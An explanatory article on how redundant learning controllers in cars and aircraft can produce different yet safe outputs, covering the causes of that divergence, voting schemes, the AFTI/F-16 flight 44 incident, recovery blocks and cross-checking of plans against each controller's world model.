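# How redundant learning controllers can behave differently and still be safe

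## What redundant learning controllers are and why they differ

A controller is a program that turns sensor readings into actions. In a car, it takes in camera images, radar echoes and the current speed, and sets the steering, throttle and braking. In a drone, it sets the speed of the rotors. A learning controller gets its behaviour mostly from training, on recorded human driving or by trial and error in a simulator, whereas older controllers follow rules that engineers wrote. Machines whose failure can kill people often carry two or three controllers for the same job, which engineers call redundancy. Each controller is a peer of the others, meaning that it sits in the same machine and could do the same work.

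A driverless car needs more than one controller because it has to keep its essential functions going after something breaks. A factory press can safely cut its own power, but a car at speed still needs something to steer it to the side of the road. If the car has only one controller, a single failure can leave it unable to drive or stop safely. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four layouts for a car that drives itself on the motorway with nobody supervising. Its models include a last resort, a stopping manoeuvre that the car stores beforehand, and assume that this manoeuvre works only some of the time.

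Driving papers usually use the word "channel" for a controller that does its own sensing and planning. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a channel as containing at least a world model, which is an estimate of the surroundings and how they will change. The channel uses this estimate to plan a path. Two channels can therefore have different estimates of what is on the road, or plan different paths from the same estimate.

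Redundancy developed as a defence against faults, which are things that break, such as a flipped bit in memory or a program that has locked up. Learned controllers can also have functional insufficiencies, which are design limits that cause danger in some situations although nothing is broken. The car industry has a separate safety standard for each, ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a car turning right at a T-junction. Every part was working as built, and the cameras detected and tracked a pedestrian, but the software failed to predict that the person would cross. The car did not slow down, and the human driver took over.

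Insufficiencies also seem to be more common than faults. Fu and colleagues reviewed more than 2,500 cases from 2021 in which test cars in California dropped out of automated driving, and found that insufficiencies caused five times as many as faults did. The ratio is rough because the companies wrote the reports themselves, some of them vaguely. It still matters for design, because a spare copy of a controller protects against a fault in the original but not against an insufficiency, which the copy shares.

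### Where the differences come from

Classical redundancy depends on replica determinism. *Replica Determinism and Flexible Scheduling in Hard Real-Time Dependable Systems* (Poledna, Burns and colleagues, 2000) defines this property as the requirement that copies without faults deliver identical outputs in an identical order within a specified time. When the property holds, a machine can find a broken copy by comparing outputs bit by bit, or let the copies vote. Learning controllers lose this property for several reasons.

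**Sensor noise and timing.** Two sensors on the same pipe may read 100 °C and 99.99 °C (figures from Poledna and colleagues). If the rule is to shut down at 100 °C, only a controller using the first reading will do so. Timing differences can also make controllers disagree. Suppose two processors run the same task, but one has a slightly faster clock. The faster processor finishes and sends its message just before a more urgent task arrives, while the slower one has to handle the urgent task first. The two processors therefore send their messages in opposite orders, and in a plant control system one might decide to shut down while the other carries on.

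Robot software has the same problem today. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) repeated one simulated task 100 times from the same starting state. When the controller and simulator exchanged messages through ROS 2, a common robotics messaging system, the delays varied and the paths drifted apart. The paths were effectively identical when a single program ran the controller and simulator in lockstep.

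Driving tests by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, show how far a small difference can grow. They froze one trained driving model and ran it ten times through each of 128 scenarios in CARLA, a widely used simulator. In 40 scenarios, the number of safety violations changed between runs. At one four-way junction, the car sometimes passed safely, sometimes got stuck nose to nose with another car, and sometimes hit it. The variation came from the simulator, since a different driving model in a second simulator, MetaDrive, repeated all 200 of its scenarios exactly. But the junction results suggest that an unchanging controller can respond to a slight shift in the position of nearby cars with a different manoeuvre.

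**Floating-point arithmetic and hardware.** Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A neural network adds up very many products, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run such networks split those sums differently depending on the chip model. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same matrix calculations on three GPU types. Where two types gave different results, 88 to 99 per cent of the output numbers differed, though by less than five millionths of the output's scale.

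Errors of that size usually make no difference, but they matter when a program scores several options and takes the highest, because two nearly tied options can change places. Cooper and colleagues studied language models, where the options are words, but robot models also choose from lists. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) assigns robot frames to codes in a vocabulary of actions, and reports that between 2.5 and 8 per cent of 10,240 assignments changed from one GPU type to another.

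The errors have time to build up during training. In *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) trained groups of eight simulated four-legged robots to walk through corridors without colliding. They ran each combination of settings and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) twice with the same code, but spread the two sets of runs differently over a cluster of mixed processors. Of 832 combinations, 389 gave results identical to the last bit and 443 did not. To find the cause, they ran one combination twice on each of two types of processor. It gave 1.604167 collisions both times on one type and 2.000000 both times on the other. Averages over eight seeds differed by only about 4 per cent between the two sets of runs, so a developer who looked only at averages would hardly have noticed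 that more than half of the individual results had changed.

Engineers can remove part of this variation. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of every addition in the main layers of a network and got bit-identical results from those layers on all three GPU types. This makes two copies agree when their inputs are identical, but real sensors do not guarantee identical inputs.

**Random training.** Training usually starts from random initial values and draws its examples in random order. Haridevan and colleagues trained a controller to hold a simulated drone in a hover. Five runs with the same seed produced identical controllers, while five runs with different seeds produced controllers that all differed. Final scores averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27 across the different seeds, and 18.43 with no spread for the repeated seed. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers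 and Dinneen in which changing just one bit of the initial values led to a vastly different trained model. On real hardware, results also vary for reasons other than the seed. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares methods for teaching a low-cost robot arm and finds that the same trained controller scores differently when retested, even with the objects back in the same ten positions.

**Learning that continues in use.** Two controllers may leave the factory as exact copies and then diverge as they keep learning, because each learns from its own experience. A controller that is driving sees the results of its own actions, while its peer sees the results of another controller's. The corridor robots give an idea of how fast this can happen. Malomgré and Simoens call independent learners in a shared environment chaotic: a rounding error changes an action, the action changes what every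 robot nearby experiences, and the next update builds on that. Those robots learned in a simulator, and the differences that set them apart were far smaller than those between two controllers with separate histories on the road.

The remaining source of difference is **deliberate diversity of design**. Engineers build controllers differently so that one cause does not make them all fail together (common-cause failure). Fu and colleagues give the example of Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, which pairs a channel that uses only cameras with one that uses only radar and lidar (ranging by laser). Each channel builds its own world model. Drago and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that channels with different software may give different outputs even when none of them has a fault.

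There is some evidence that using different controllers is worth the drawbacks. Fu and colleagues tested three real driving systems one at a time in simulated traffic, with a script driving the car so that all three met the same scenes. Apollo, the most capable, missed 2 objects; Autoware.Auto, in a version meant for parking, missed 4; and openpilot, built for motorways, missed 17. Yet in one run Apollo detected a cyclist only after the bicycle had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto detected it as it reached the crossroads. The test shows that the systems' perception can be complementary, but because none of them was steering, it does not show whether a car could have switched between them in time.

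### An obstacle in the middle of the lane

All these causes rest on the fact that a driving situation often has more than one good answer. *How Many Futures Are Enough?* (2026) notes that the same view and route can allow different speeds, paths and decisions about who gives way. Two paths can also differ numerically but amount to the same decision. The safe set contains all acceptably safe actions in a given situation, whichever controller proposes them, and its shape determines what a difference between controllers means.

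Take a car approaching an obstacle in the centre of its lane. The controller has to choose a lateral offset, how far to move sideways, with minus for left and plus for right. Below 1.5 metres the car clips the obstacle, and beyond 3 metres it leaves the road. An offset is therefore safe if it lies between 1.5 and 3 metres on either side:

safe set = [−3, −1.5] ∪ [1.5, 3]

Two redundant controllers in a car can make different proposals that are both safe. For example, one might propose passing an obstacle at −2 metres and the other at +2 metres. Averaging the two gives 0, which drives the car straight into the obstacle. In another machine, the controllers propose 1.2 and 1.6, which nearly agree, but the one that chose 1.2 is about to hit something.

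| Proposed offsets (m) | Difference (m) | Are both safe? | Average (m) | Is the average safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 and +2.0 | 4.0 | Yes | 0.0 | No |
| 1.2 and 1.6 | 0.4 | No, 1.2 is too small | 1.4 | No |
| 1.8 and 2.2 | 0.4 | Yes | 2.0 | Yes |
| −1.0 and +2.8 | 3.8 | No, −1.0 is too small | 0.9 | No |

Similarity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The pairs 1.2 and 1.6, and 1.8 and 2.2, are equally far apart, but only one of them is safe. No tolerance fixes this, because a check that accepts any two offsets closer than some limit would need a limit above 4 metres to accept −2 and +2, and a limit of 0.4 metres or less to reject 1.2 and 1.6. Averaging can also fail, because the safe offsets lie on both sides of the obstacle and the midpoint between two of them can fall in the unsafe gap. The average of two safe offsets on the same side would be safe.

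Tiny errors also matter in scenes like this example. Left and right are about equally good, so a controller that scores both sides and picks the better one may be close to a tie, and a difference in the last digit of a sum can change its output from −2 to +2 metres. Two controllers may disagree by 4 metres only because their chips added the same numbers in a different order.

Fu and colleagues also use a left-or-right case as an example of channels that differ safely. They warn that agreement can be unsafe, using a scene in which a child is crossing the street and two of three channels plan to drive straight on, while only the third plans to stop. They still give similarity some weight, because an object is more likely to be at a particular spot if several sufficiently different and reliable channels place it there. Such agreement is evidence about the road, but it doesn't establish whether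 a particular action is safe.

A machine with such controllers needs an acceptance test, which checks whether a proposed action lies in the safe set, regardless of what the checking controller would have done. A controller that prefers −2 should accept its peer's +2 and reject 1.2. Because it relies only on its own world model, it can block a safe action (a false veto) or let a dangerous one through (a missed veto).

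The machine also needs a way to block an action before it reaches the steering. Otherwise, a controller could recognise the action 1.2 as dangerous but be unable to stop it.

Finally, it needs a rule for choosing, because −2 and +2 may both pass the test and the car can take only one. A component called the arbiter applies this rule, and engineers keep the arbiter simple so that they can verify it. The rule must also prevent rapid switching, because a car that alternates rapidly between −2 and +2 stays near the middle of the lane, much as if it had averaged them. If no proposal passes, the arbiter uses a fallback such as a controlled stop.

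## When comparing outputs works and when it fails

Comparing outputs requires no knowledge of the job, whereas an acceptance test must contain some, such as where a car can safely drive. The same few lines of code can check whether two rudder angles or two valve positions match. Papadopoulos (1983), in *Data Flow Models for Fault-Tolerant Computation*, argued that in deterministic systems a bit-for-bit comparison of redundant outputs is the most reliable way to detect and isolate faults. He was contrasting it with a reasonableness test, which judges an output using knowledge of the program's function and inputs. His argument does not extend to systems in which healthy copies can give different answers, so engineers have worked hard to keep copies identical.

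### Exact voting

In exact majority voting, several copies of a controller each compute the same command, and a voter passes on the value that is bit-for-bit identical in more than half of them. With three copies, two healthy ones outvote a faulty one, and the machine keeps running without anyone having to diagnose the fault. Outvoting f faulty copies takes 2f + 1 copies in total, so that the f + 1 healthy ones form a majority.

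The copies also have to stay matched from one moment to the next, since most controllers have memory. A cruise control, for example, keeps a running total of how far the speed has been off target. The standard method for keeping copies in step is state-machine replication. Let s be the controller's memory at step t, x its input and y its output. Every copy runs the same two functions:

y(t) = G(s(t), x(t))

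s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t))

Copies that start with the same memory and receive the same inputs in the same order will produce the same first output and the same updated memory, so every later step will match too. Exact voting and state-machine replication both rely on replica determinism, so F and G must each give only one result for a given memory and input.

Identical inputs are hard to arrange because a faulty sensor can send different values to different computers. *IGOR*, a paper by Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues on computers for spacecraft and aircraft, describes a system in which three sensors report to four computers. Two sensors give 5 and 7. The third is faulty and sends 3 to one computer and 8 to the rest. If each computer took the middle of its three readings, the first would calculate with 5 and the others with 7, and healthy computers would produce different outputs. The computers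 therefore exchange what they received and agree on one set of readings, here 5, 7 and 8. Each healthy computer then picks 7 and runs the same calculation on it.

### Voting with a tolerance

When exact matches are unrealistic, engineers use inexact voting, which counts outputs as equal if they differ by less than a set threshold. *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) describes such a tolerance window in NASA's experimental aircraft. The window limits how far a signal may differ from the other channels' signals and how long it may do so before the system treats it as failed. The time limit keeps a brief spike from disabling a healthy channel.

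The voter's threshold should lie between δ, the largest difference that can arise between the outputs of two healthy controllers, and m, the smallest error that puts the machine in danger. If the threshold is below δ, the voter will sometimes reject a healthy controller, and if it is above m, a dangerous output can pass as a match for a healthy one. A good setting therefore exists only if δ is smaller than m. Copies of one program with slightly different sensor readings often meet this condition. Separately trained planners may not, because two healthy ones can pass an obstacle on opposite sides.

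Tolerance also makes a majority ambiguous. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three controllers output 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. The second output matches both of the others, but the first and third do not match each other. The voter needs a further rule to decide whether all three agree or one is faulty, and which value to send on. Voters commonly send the middle value. NASA's F-8, an early aircraft with digital flight controls, used the middle of three good sensor readings, and the average of two once one sensor had failed. Taking the middle value limits the effect of one wild reading, but it relies on the healthy readings being close together.

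### Two correct programs with different answers

A small difference between the results of correct programs can become a large one when each program uses its result to make a yes-or-no decision. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, describe this problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to the same specification to make shared mistakes less likely. When these programs compare numbers calculated with finite precision, there is no guarantee that they will all reach the same answer, so they can fail to produce a majority even though each one is correct.

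For example, two programs must each brake a car hard if it will hit the vehicle ahead in less than 2 seconds. The gap is 18.8 metres and is closing at 9.4 metres per second. Both programs round to three significant digits after each operation. Program A divides the gap by the closing speed. Program B first calculates 1 ÷ 9.4, which rounds to 0.106, and then multiplies the gap by that.

| Step | Program A | Program B |
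|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 18.8 ÷ 9.4 | 18.8 × 0.106 |
| Time to collision | 2.00 s | 1.99 s |
| Less than 2 seconds? | No | Yes |
| Braking command | None | Full |

A difference of half a per cent in the estimates produces commands that differ by the full range of the brakes. If the specification keeps emergency braking on until the car has stopped, the programs will stay in different modes for several seconds, even if their later estimates match exactly.

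More digits would make such cases rarer, but the programs would still disagree on some inputs near the boundary. Rounding before the comparison only moves the boundary. If both programs round to one decimal place, 2.00 and 1.99 both become 2.0 and the disagreement disappears, but estimates of 1.95 and 1.94 now become 2.0 and 1.9. The programs can dependably avoid the problem by exchanging their estimates and settling on one before comparing it with 2 seconds. That requires every program to calculate a time to collision, which limits how differently the teams can design them. A neural network that goes straight from camera images to steering may have no such estimate to exchange.

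### Flight 44 of the AFTI/F-16

A similar chain of events disabled most of the flight control system of a real aircraft, the AFTI/F-16, a fighter that NASA, the US Air Force and the US Navy used to test new technology. Three digital computers controlled its surfaces, with a simpler analogue system as a backup. Earlier aircraft had needed four channels to keep working after any two failures, and the AFTI designers wanted to do the same with three. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) gives the test record in detail.

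The computers were asynchronous. Each ran on its own clock and could be at a different point in the program from the others at any moment. According to *Design for Validation*, the developers believed that synchronised channels would be more vulnerable to a single lightning strike or burst of electromagnetic interference. But running asynchronously made healthy channels differ more, because they read the sensors at slightly different times.

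The designers first set the failure threshold for commands to the control surfaces at 15 per cent of the full range. An error had to persist for four rounds of calculation, about 62 milliseconds, before the system declared a failure. Fast manoeuvres produced larger differences between healthy computers, so the designers had to add the command's rate of change to the threshold. If a surface had moved by 5 per cent of its range in the previous round, the threshold rose to 20 per cent. The check was therefore loosest when the aircraft was manoeuvring hard. Even in steady flight, a computer could be wrong by a tenth of the full range indefinitely without crossing the threshold.

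The window was wide, but it still rejected healthy channels. Over the flight tests, Mackall counted fifteen false failures and one real failure, which engineers traced to a pushed-back pin in the wiring. The false failures came from timing differences between the computers combined with in-flight conditions such as sensor noise.

The worst case came on flight 44, when the pilot was flying at about 170 knots with the rudder pedals fully pressed. In some control modes, the software faded out pedal commands below 170 knots because the aircraft was harder to control at low speed. Sensor noise and timing gave the three computers airspeeds that differed by 3 knots, less than 2 per cent. Each computer therefore let through a different share of the pedal command and used the result as the starting value of an integrator, code that adds up its input over time. Because the starting values differed,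 the computers' commands to the canards (small wings near the nose) drifted apart. Each computer then compared its own command with the other two, matched neither, and declared both of the other computers failed.

In that situation the aircraft was supposed to switch to its analogue backup. It did not, because the designers had considered two simultaneous failures impossible and the software did not handle them. Although no hardware had failed, the pilot could not reset the system, and landed safely with one computer in control.

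Single channels had already raised false alarms three times, and the team had accepted the risk of several failing together. Ground tests had exercised the same control modes for months, but never with a large enough difference in the air-pressure readings to expose the problem. Mackall concluded that asynchronous operation had made the system untestable, because nobody could try every possible timing relationship between three computers.

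### Repairs and what they cost

Most repairs try to restore the conditions for state-machine replication. Mackall's main advice was to compare channels only when they work on identical inputs. In the system that Loveless and colleagues describe, agreeing on those inputs takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f faulty computers. It also takes more than 3f computers, because a faulty one can send different values to different peers. A round can take several milliseconds on a large aircraft network, so agreement often takes 10 milliseconds or more. The total delay from sensor to actuator can be 1.5 to 2 times that of a single computer. Messages also grow between rounds, so four computers that need to agree on 250 bytes have to broadcast 2,250 bytes in the second round.

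IGOR, the method that Loveless and colleagues propose, reduces this delay. While the computers are still agreeing on which sensor's reading to use, each one runs the calculation on every reading at once, on separate processor cores. Once they agree, they keep the result for the chosen reading and discard the others. In tests with NASA's flight software framework, this cut the delay by a factor of up to 1.75, but it requires more computation.

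A common clock removes another source of difference. In the synchronous aircraft that Regenie and colleagues describe, a hardware signal lines up all channels at fixed points in the program. This makes the channels more predictable and makes it easier to test them and find failures. But the design needs extra hardware and software. Each channel also relies on signals from the others, and a channel whose signal arrives late counts as failed.

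Replicas can reach different decisions even when their inputs match. Papadopoulos gives the example of a time-out, where a program stops waiting for a message after a set time. A message that arrives at the last moment may be in time for one copy and too late for another, because the outcome depends on whether the message or the time-out came first. One remedy is to let a single replica decide and send its decision to the others. The AFTI/F-16 did something similar with its surface commands. As long as there was no failure, all three channels used the value from channel B, so that the actuators would not detect differences between them. The drawback is that the other replicas also copy a bad decision, unless a separate check catches it. This may hardly matter for the order of two messages, since either order will often do as long as every copy uses the same one. It matters more when choosing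 which way to steer round an obstacle, because one of the options may be dangerous.

The replicas can also vote on the decision itself. On the AFTI/F-16, a software switch in the roll control sometimes changed position in one computer but not the others, and the resulting mismatch looked like a hardware failure. The engineers changed the software so that the computers voted on the switch, and extensive simulations showed no problem. On the first flight that repeated the conditions, the false failure appeared again. The new software took the vote but still set the switch from the old, unvoted value. The simulations missed this mistake because they left out sensor noise.

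*Maintaining Consistency Among Distributed Control Nodes*, by Forsberg, Nadjm-Tehrani and colleagues, proposes a design for the Swedish Gripen fighter that combines inexact and exact voting. Seven computers, one at each main control surface, calculate commands for all seven surfaces and exchange them. For continuous values such as a surface angle, each computer takes the mean. For discrete choices such as the flight mode, the computers take an exact majority vote and wait one cycle before acting on it, so that they all change mode together. The design tolerates brief disagreements instead of requiring strict replica determinism. Taking the mean works because all seven computers run the same control program, so values from healthy computers stay close together.

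Internal memory is the remaining problem. A replica that restarts after a fault has lost its running totals, so its outputs may disagree with its peers' for some time. *Consensual Resilient Control* (Matovic, Graczyk and colleagues, 2023) converts controllers with memory into a form that lets a fresh copy recover without any stored state. For example, if a controller's command is a multiple of the current error plus a running total, a fresh copy could recover the total by taking the last agreed command and subtracting the multiple of the error at that moment.

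Quick recovery lets the machine use fewer replicas. Two matching outputs are enough to show that a single fault has not corrupted the command, while outvoting a fault takes three replicas. If the outputs do not match, the machine can go without a new command for that cycle and continue with refreshed replicas in the next. Matovic and colleagues demonstrated the method on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep balanced upright. Using fewer replicas depends on the physical system staying stable when it occasionally misses a command. Many systems do, but this has to be established for each one.

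None of these repairs makes independently trained planners agree. The repairs equalise the inputs x, the memory s, and the timing and order of events. They don't change the functions F and G, which are already the same in every copy. Separately trained planners have different functions, so they can give different outputs even with identical inputs, a common clock and exact arithmetic. Copying memory from one to the other would not help, because the same internal number can represent something different in each network, or nothing at all. If one planner's choice overrides the other's, the commands match, but the overridden planner no longer provides a check on the other.

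Engineers can make the functions equal by installing the same trained network twice. That is a reasonable defence against broken hardware, but not against functional insufficiencies, because both copies share them.

### Where comparison still works

Comparing outputs remains useful in the parts of a machine where the controllers are copies of each other. Lucchetti, Graczyk and Völp (2023), in *Toward resilient autonomous driving*, added redundancy to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo's perception module detects objects, a prediction module estimates where they will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The team ran three copies of the control module and put a voter between them and the car.

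The voter compares only commands with timestamps in the same 5-millisecond window and passes on a command that at least two copies support. If there is no majority, it skips the window. This masks one faulty copy, whether the cause is an accident or an attack, as long as the copies fail independently. The design relies on the voter and one other component always working correctly, so the team kept each under 100 lines of code. They tested the design with Apollo driving in the SVL simulator.

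They chose the control module because it used the least memory. Perception and prediction rely on large neural networks, and running three copies of them would have needed too much graphics hardware. They proposed restarting the perception module instead. Until it is running again, the car would rely on saved predictions of where other road users will go.

Voting also suits the control module because all three copies receive the same path from a single planner. The planner has already chosen between left and right, so the outputs of healthy copies differ little. The voter can therefore detect a copy that follows the path wrongly, but it gives no protection if the path leads into an obstacle.

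In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues compare the outputs of two copies of a complete driving program, including its neural networks. Their system, DiverseAV, alternates sensor readings between the copies, so one gets the first camera frame, the other gets the second, and so on. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so the copies should produce similar steering, throttle and brake commands. The system raises an alarm if the commands differ more than they do in normal driving.

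The frames look alike, but their binary data differs greatly. Suppose a grey pixel changes from brightness 95 to 96 in each of its three colours. A person cannot see the change, but it flips 18 of the pixel's 24 bits, because 95 is 01011111 in binary and 96 is 01100000. This matters because both copies run on the same processor. If that processor has a permanent fault and both copies receive identical data, as exact voting requires, the fault may corrupt them in the same way and their outputs will still match. Different data makes it likely that the corrupted outputs will differ.

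Each copy handles half the frames, so a processor sized for one program can run both, although they need twice the memory. Despite each copy's lower frame rate, DiverseAV caused no safety problems in any of Jha and colleagues' simulated drives. They also cite earlier work in which cameras could safely drop from 30 to 10 frames a second in many situations.

The test of DiverseAV's alarm ran an open-source driving program in a simulator and deliberately corrupted the results of processor instructions. A temporary fault corrupted a single instruction, and a permanent one corrupted every instruction of a chosen type. For faults in the graphics processor, 87 per cent of DiverseAV's alarms were correct, and it detected 87 per cent of the faults that endangered the car. For a single copy of the program that looked for sudden jumps in its own commands, the figures were 17 and 52 per cent respectively.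 Faults in the central processor either had no effect or caused errors, such as crashes, that the computer could detect without DiverseAV.

DiverseAV raised no alarm in any run without a fault, so its false alarms must have come from injected faults that turned out to be harmless. The lack of alarms in those fault-free runs also suggests that the two copies never faced such a close choice between passing an obstacle on the left or the right that consecutive frames would lead them to choose differently, or at least that no such choice made them diverge for long. More varied driving might produce such cases.

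With only two copies, the system can detect that something is wrong but cannot tell which copy to trust. Jha and colleagues assume that a separate fallback takes over and brings the car to a safe state. They do not cover broken sensors or the neural network's mistakes on unfamiliar scenes. If the network fails to recognise a pedestrian in one frame, its copy will probably fail on the next frame too, and the two commands will match.

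## How one controller judges another's proposed action

A controller can check a peer's plan in two ways. It can compute its own plan and compare the two, or it can test whether the peer's plan is safe given the controller's own estimate of the road.

On an industry panel reported in TTTech Auto's *We need to have redundancy*, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued for testing plans instead of comparing them, because for many functions "there isn't a single right answer". He favours a doer/checker layout, in which the doer drives and the checker tests its plan against acceptance criteria. Stefan Poledna, TTTech Auto's chief technology officer, added that a checker only has to test a path, not produce one. Engineers can therefore build it quite differently from the doer, which makes it less likely that one cause will make both fail.

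### The acceptance test in recovery blocks

The acceptance test is about fifty years old. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), which first appeared in 1975, described how programs could survive mistakes in their own design, as opposed to hardware failures. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) identifies it as the paper that introduced the "recovery block".

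A recovery block holds several programs, called alternates, that do the same job, and a single acceptance test. In *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), the computer runs the preferred alternate first and applies the test to its result. If the result passes, the program moves on. If it fails, or if the alternate crashes or takes too long, the computer restores its memory to its state before the block and tries the next alternate. If every alternate fails, the block reports an error to the surrounding program.

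The same test applies to all the alternates and checks that the result lies in the range that the surrounding program can use. Melliar-Smith's example is a block that sorts a list of numbers. The test checks that the numbers are in order and that their sum has not changed. If the list is 3, 1, 2, the correct answer 1, 2, 3 passes, but so would 2, 2, 2. A full check that the output contains the original numbers would take more computation, so the designer has to decide how strict to make the test.

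Alternates can also be designed to do less. In another of Melliar-Smith's examples, the block has to add an item to a list. The first two alternates add it by different methods, a later one leaves the item out, and the last also discards the old list and returns an empty one. All these results can pass, because the surrounding program can continue with any consistent list. Similarly, a controlled stop is an acceptable result for a car, even though it does not get the passengers to their destination.

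*Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (Randell, Lee and Treleaven, 1978) explains why such tests check whether a result is acceptable rather than whether it is correct. A test can use only information available inside the system. A stock control program, for example, cannot detect that someone has entered a plausible but false delivery. A controller has the same problem with its world model. If its cameras have missed a pedestrian, the test will still run without error, but it will check the proposed action against an empty road.

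The quality of the test matters more than the number of alternates, as Melliar-Smith showed with a simple probability model. Let f be the chance that an alternate produces a wrong result, and g the chance that the test misses it. If all mistakes are independent and f is small, the chance that a single block passes on a wrong result is roughly

f × g

The number of alternates does not appear, provided that there are at least two. But some design mistakes affect every alternate and the test too. If these occur with probability F, the result becomes roughly

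f × g + F

Suppose f is 10 in 10,000, g is one in ten and F is 2 in 10,000. The block then passes on about 3 wrong results in 10,000, compared with 12 for a single program without a test. Even a test that caught every independent mistake would leave 2. Melliar-Smith expected thorough testing of flight software to remove most of the independent mistakes before the aircraft entered service, leaving mainly shared ones. He concluded that recovery blocks alone would not make flight control reliable enough.

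He did see another use for them, in which a manufacturer could keep a simple, thoroughly validated program together with its test and run an improved program as the preferred alternate. Some cars on sale now have a similar layout. NVIDIA describes its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a learned system that does the core driving, alongside a classical safety system that adds redundancy and guardrails.

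Recovery blocks need two changes before they suit a car. Because a swerve can't be undone the way a computer's memory can be restored, the test has to run before the action and predict its consequences. That prediction depends on a world model, so controllers with different world models can judge the same plan differently.

### Every plan against every world model

One way to judge the controllers' plans is to test each plan against every controller's world model. Each controller publishes its plan, which gives the planned positions and speeds for the next few seconds, and its world model, which contains the road edges, detected objects and their predicted paths. A shared component scores the risk in each pairing of plan and world model, nine pairings for three controllers or sixteen for four, and passes the scores to the arbiter.

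*The Safety Shell* scores each pairing with the formula

R(i, j, τ) = Σ P(E) × S(E)

R is the risk of controller j's plan in controller i's world model, τ seconds from now. The sum covers every kind of harmful event E, such as a collision or a loss of control. P is the probability of the event, estimated from familiar measures such as the time to collision. S is its severity, which for collisions with people or vehicles ranges from 1 to 2 depending on impact speed. The calculation covers the next 3 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, so three controllers produce about 270 risk values, and it is repeated ten times a second. A plan counts as unreasonably risky if R reaches 0.25 at any step in any world model.

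Suppose three controllers, A, B and C, are approaching a pedestrian who is about to cross. Only C has detected her, and it plans to stop. A and B plan to drive on, B slightly more slowly. In C's world model, the chance of hitting her is 0.4 under either A's plan or B's. The severity is 1.5 at A's speed and 1.4 at B's, so the risks are 0.60 and 0.56. The table gives the highest risk in each pairing over the next 3 seconds. All numbers are invented.

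| | A's plan: drive on | B's plan: drive on | C's plan: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's world model (no pedestrian) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| B's world model (no pedestrian) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| C's world model (pedestrian) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Highest | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

A majority vote on the commands selects driving on, because A and B propose nearly the same command. A vote on what is on the road also goes against C, because A's and B's world models match too. Having each controller check only its own plan does not help, because each rates its own plan as safe (0.02, 0.03 and 0.08). The danger shows up only when C's world model is used to evaluate the other two plans.

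How the machine combines the scores also matters. If it averages them, the two plans to drive on score 0.21 and 0.20, below the limit of 0.25, because the two controllers that cannot see the pedestrian bring down the average. Both plans also pass a majority vote, two to one. The machine rules them out only if it uses the highest score in each column.

*The Safety Shell* includes a simulated scene with two channels. The first places a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second correctly places the pedestrian at the roadside, about to step out. When the shared component tests the first channel's plan against the second channel's world model, the risk crosses the limit 1.8 seconds ahead, but the first channel's own world model gives no warning.

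The matrix cannot establish which controller is right. *The Safety Shell* points out that no channel measures the true state of the road, so a disagreement shows only that at least one channel is wrong. A high score means only that the plan would be dangerous if a particular controller's view of the road were correct.

### The Daruma pattern

Fu and colleagues built a design pattern called Daruma around this matrix. A design pattern is a reusable layout whose parts engineers can fill in differently. In Daruma, the channels run side by side, and a component for cross-channel analysis tests their plans and world models against one another. A "safety fusion" component combines the results with ordinary fault monitoring into one safety score per channel. The arbiter then selects a channel based on safety scores, comfort and progress.

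Much of the information Daruma needs already exists inside the channels, since test cars often show detected objects and planned paths on a screen. Fu and colleagues also want channels to share their view of the traffic rules. In their example, one channel plans to stop and another plans to accelerate. If the first channel reports a red light along with its plan, the second can receive a low safety score. Without that report, the stop might seem needlessly cautious, because accelerating looks better for the journey.

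Fu and colleagues propose three ways to carry out the checks. The simplest, a geometric overlay, draws the car and the other objects as two- or three-dimensional shapes, moves them along their planned or predicted paths, and checks whether the car would overlap an object or leave the road. It accepts paths on both sides of an obstacle if neither touches anything, so a safe disagreement between controllers does not end the automated drive. But it gives only a yes or no, and it accepts a plan that leaves ten centimetres between the car and a cyclist unless engineers draw the shapes larger than the objects.

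Risk calculation, as in *The Safety Shell*, replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability of collision. It can distinguish a narrow pass at walking speed from the same pass at 80 kilometres an hour, and it shows how far ahead the danger is. Fu and colleagues expect this to keep automated driving available more of the time, because a channel can correct a brief mistake before anything has to intervene.

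The last option is a learned check. Fu and colleagues cite RiskNet, a neural network that estimates collision risk from how points move across camera images, and suggest that a similar network could take the channels' plans and world models as input. Such a network might detect dangers that nobody had written a formula for. It could also have functional insufficiencies, so engineers would have to test it as carefully as the controllers it checks.

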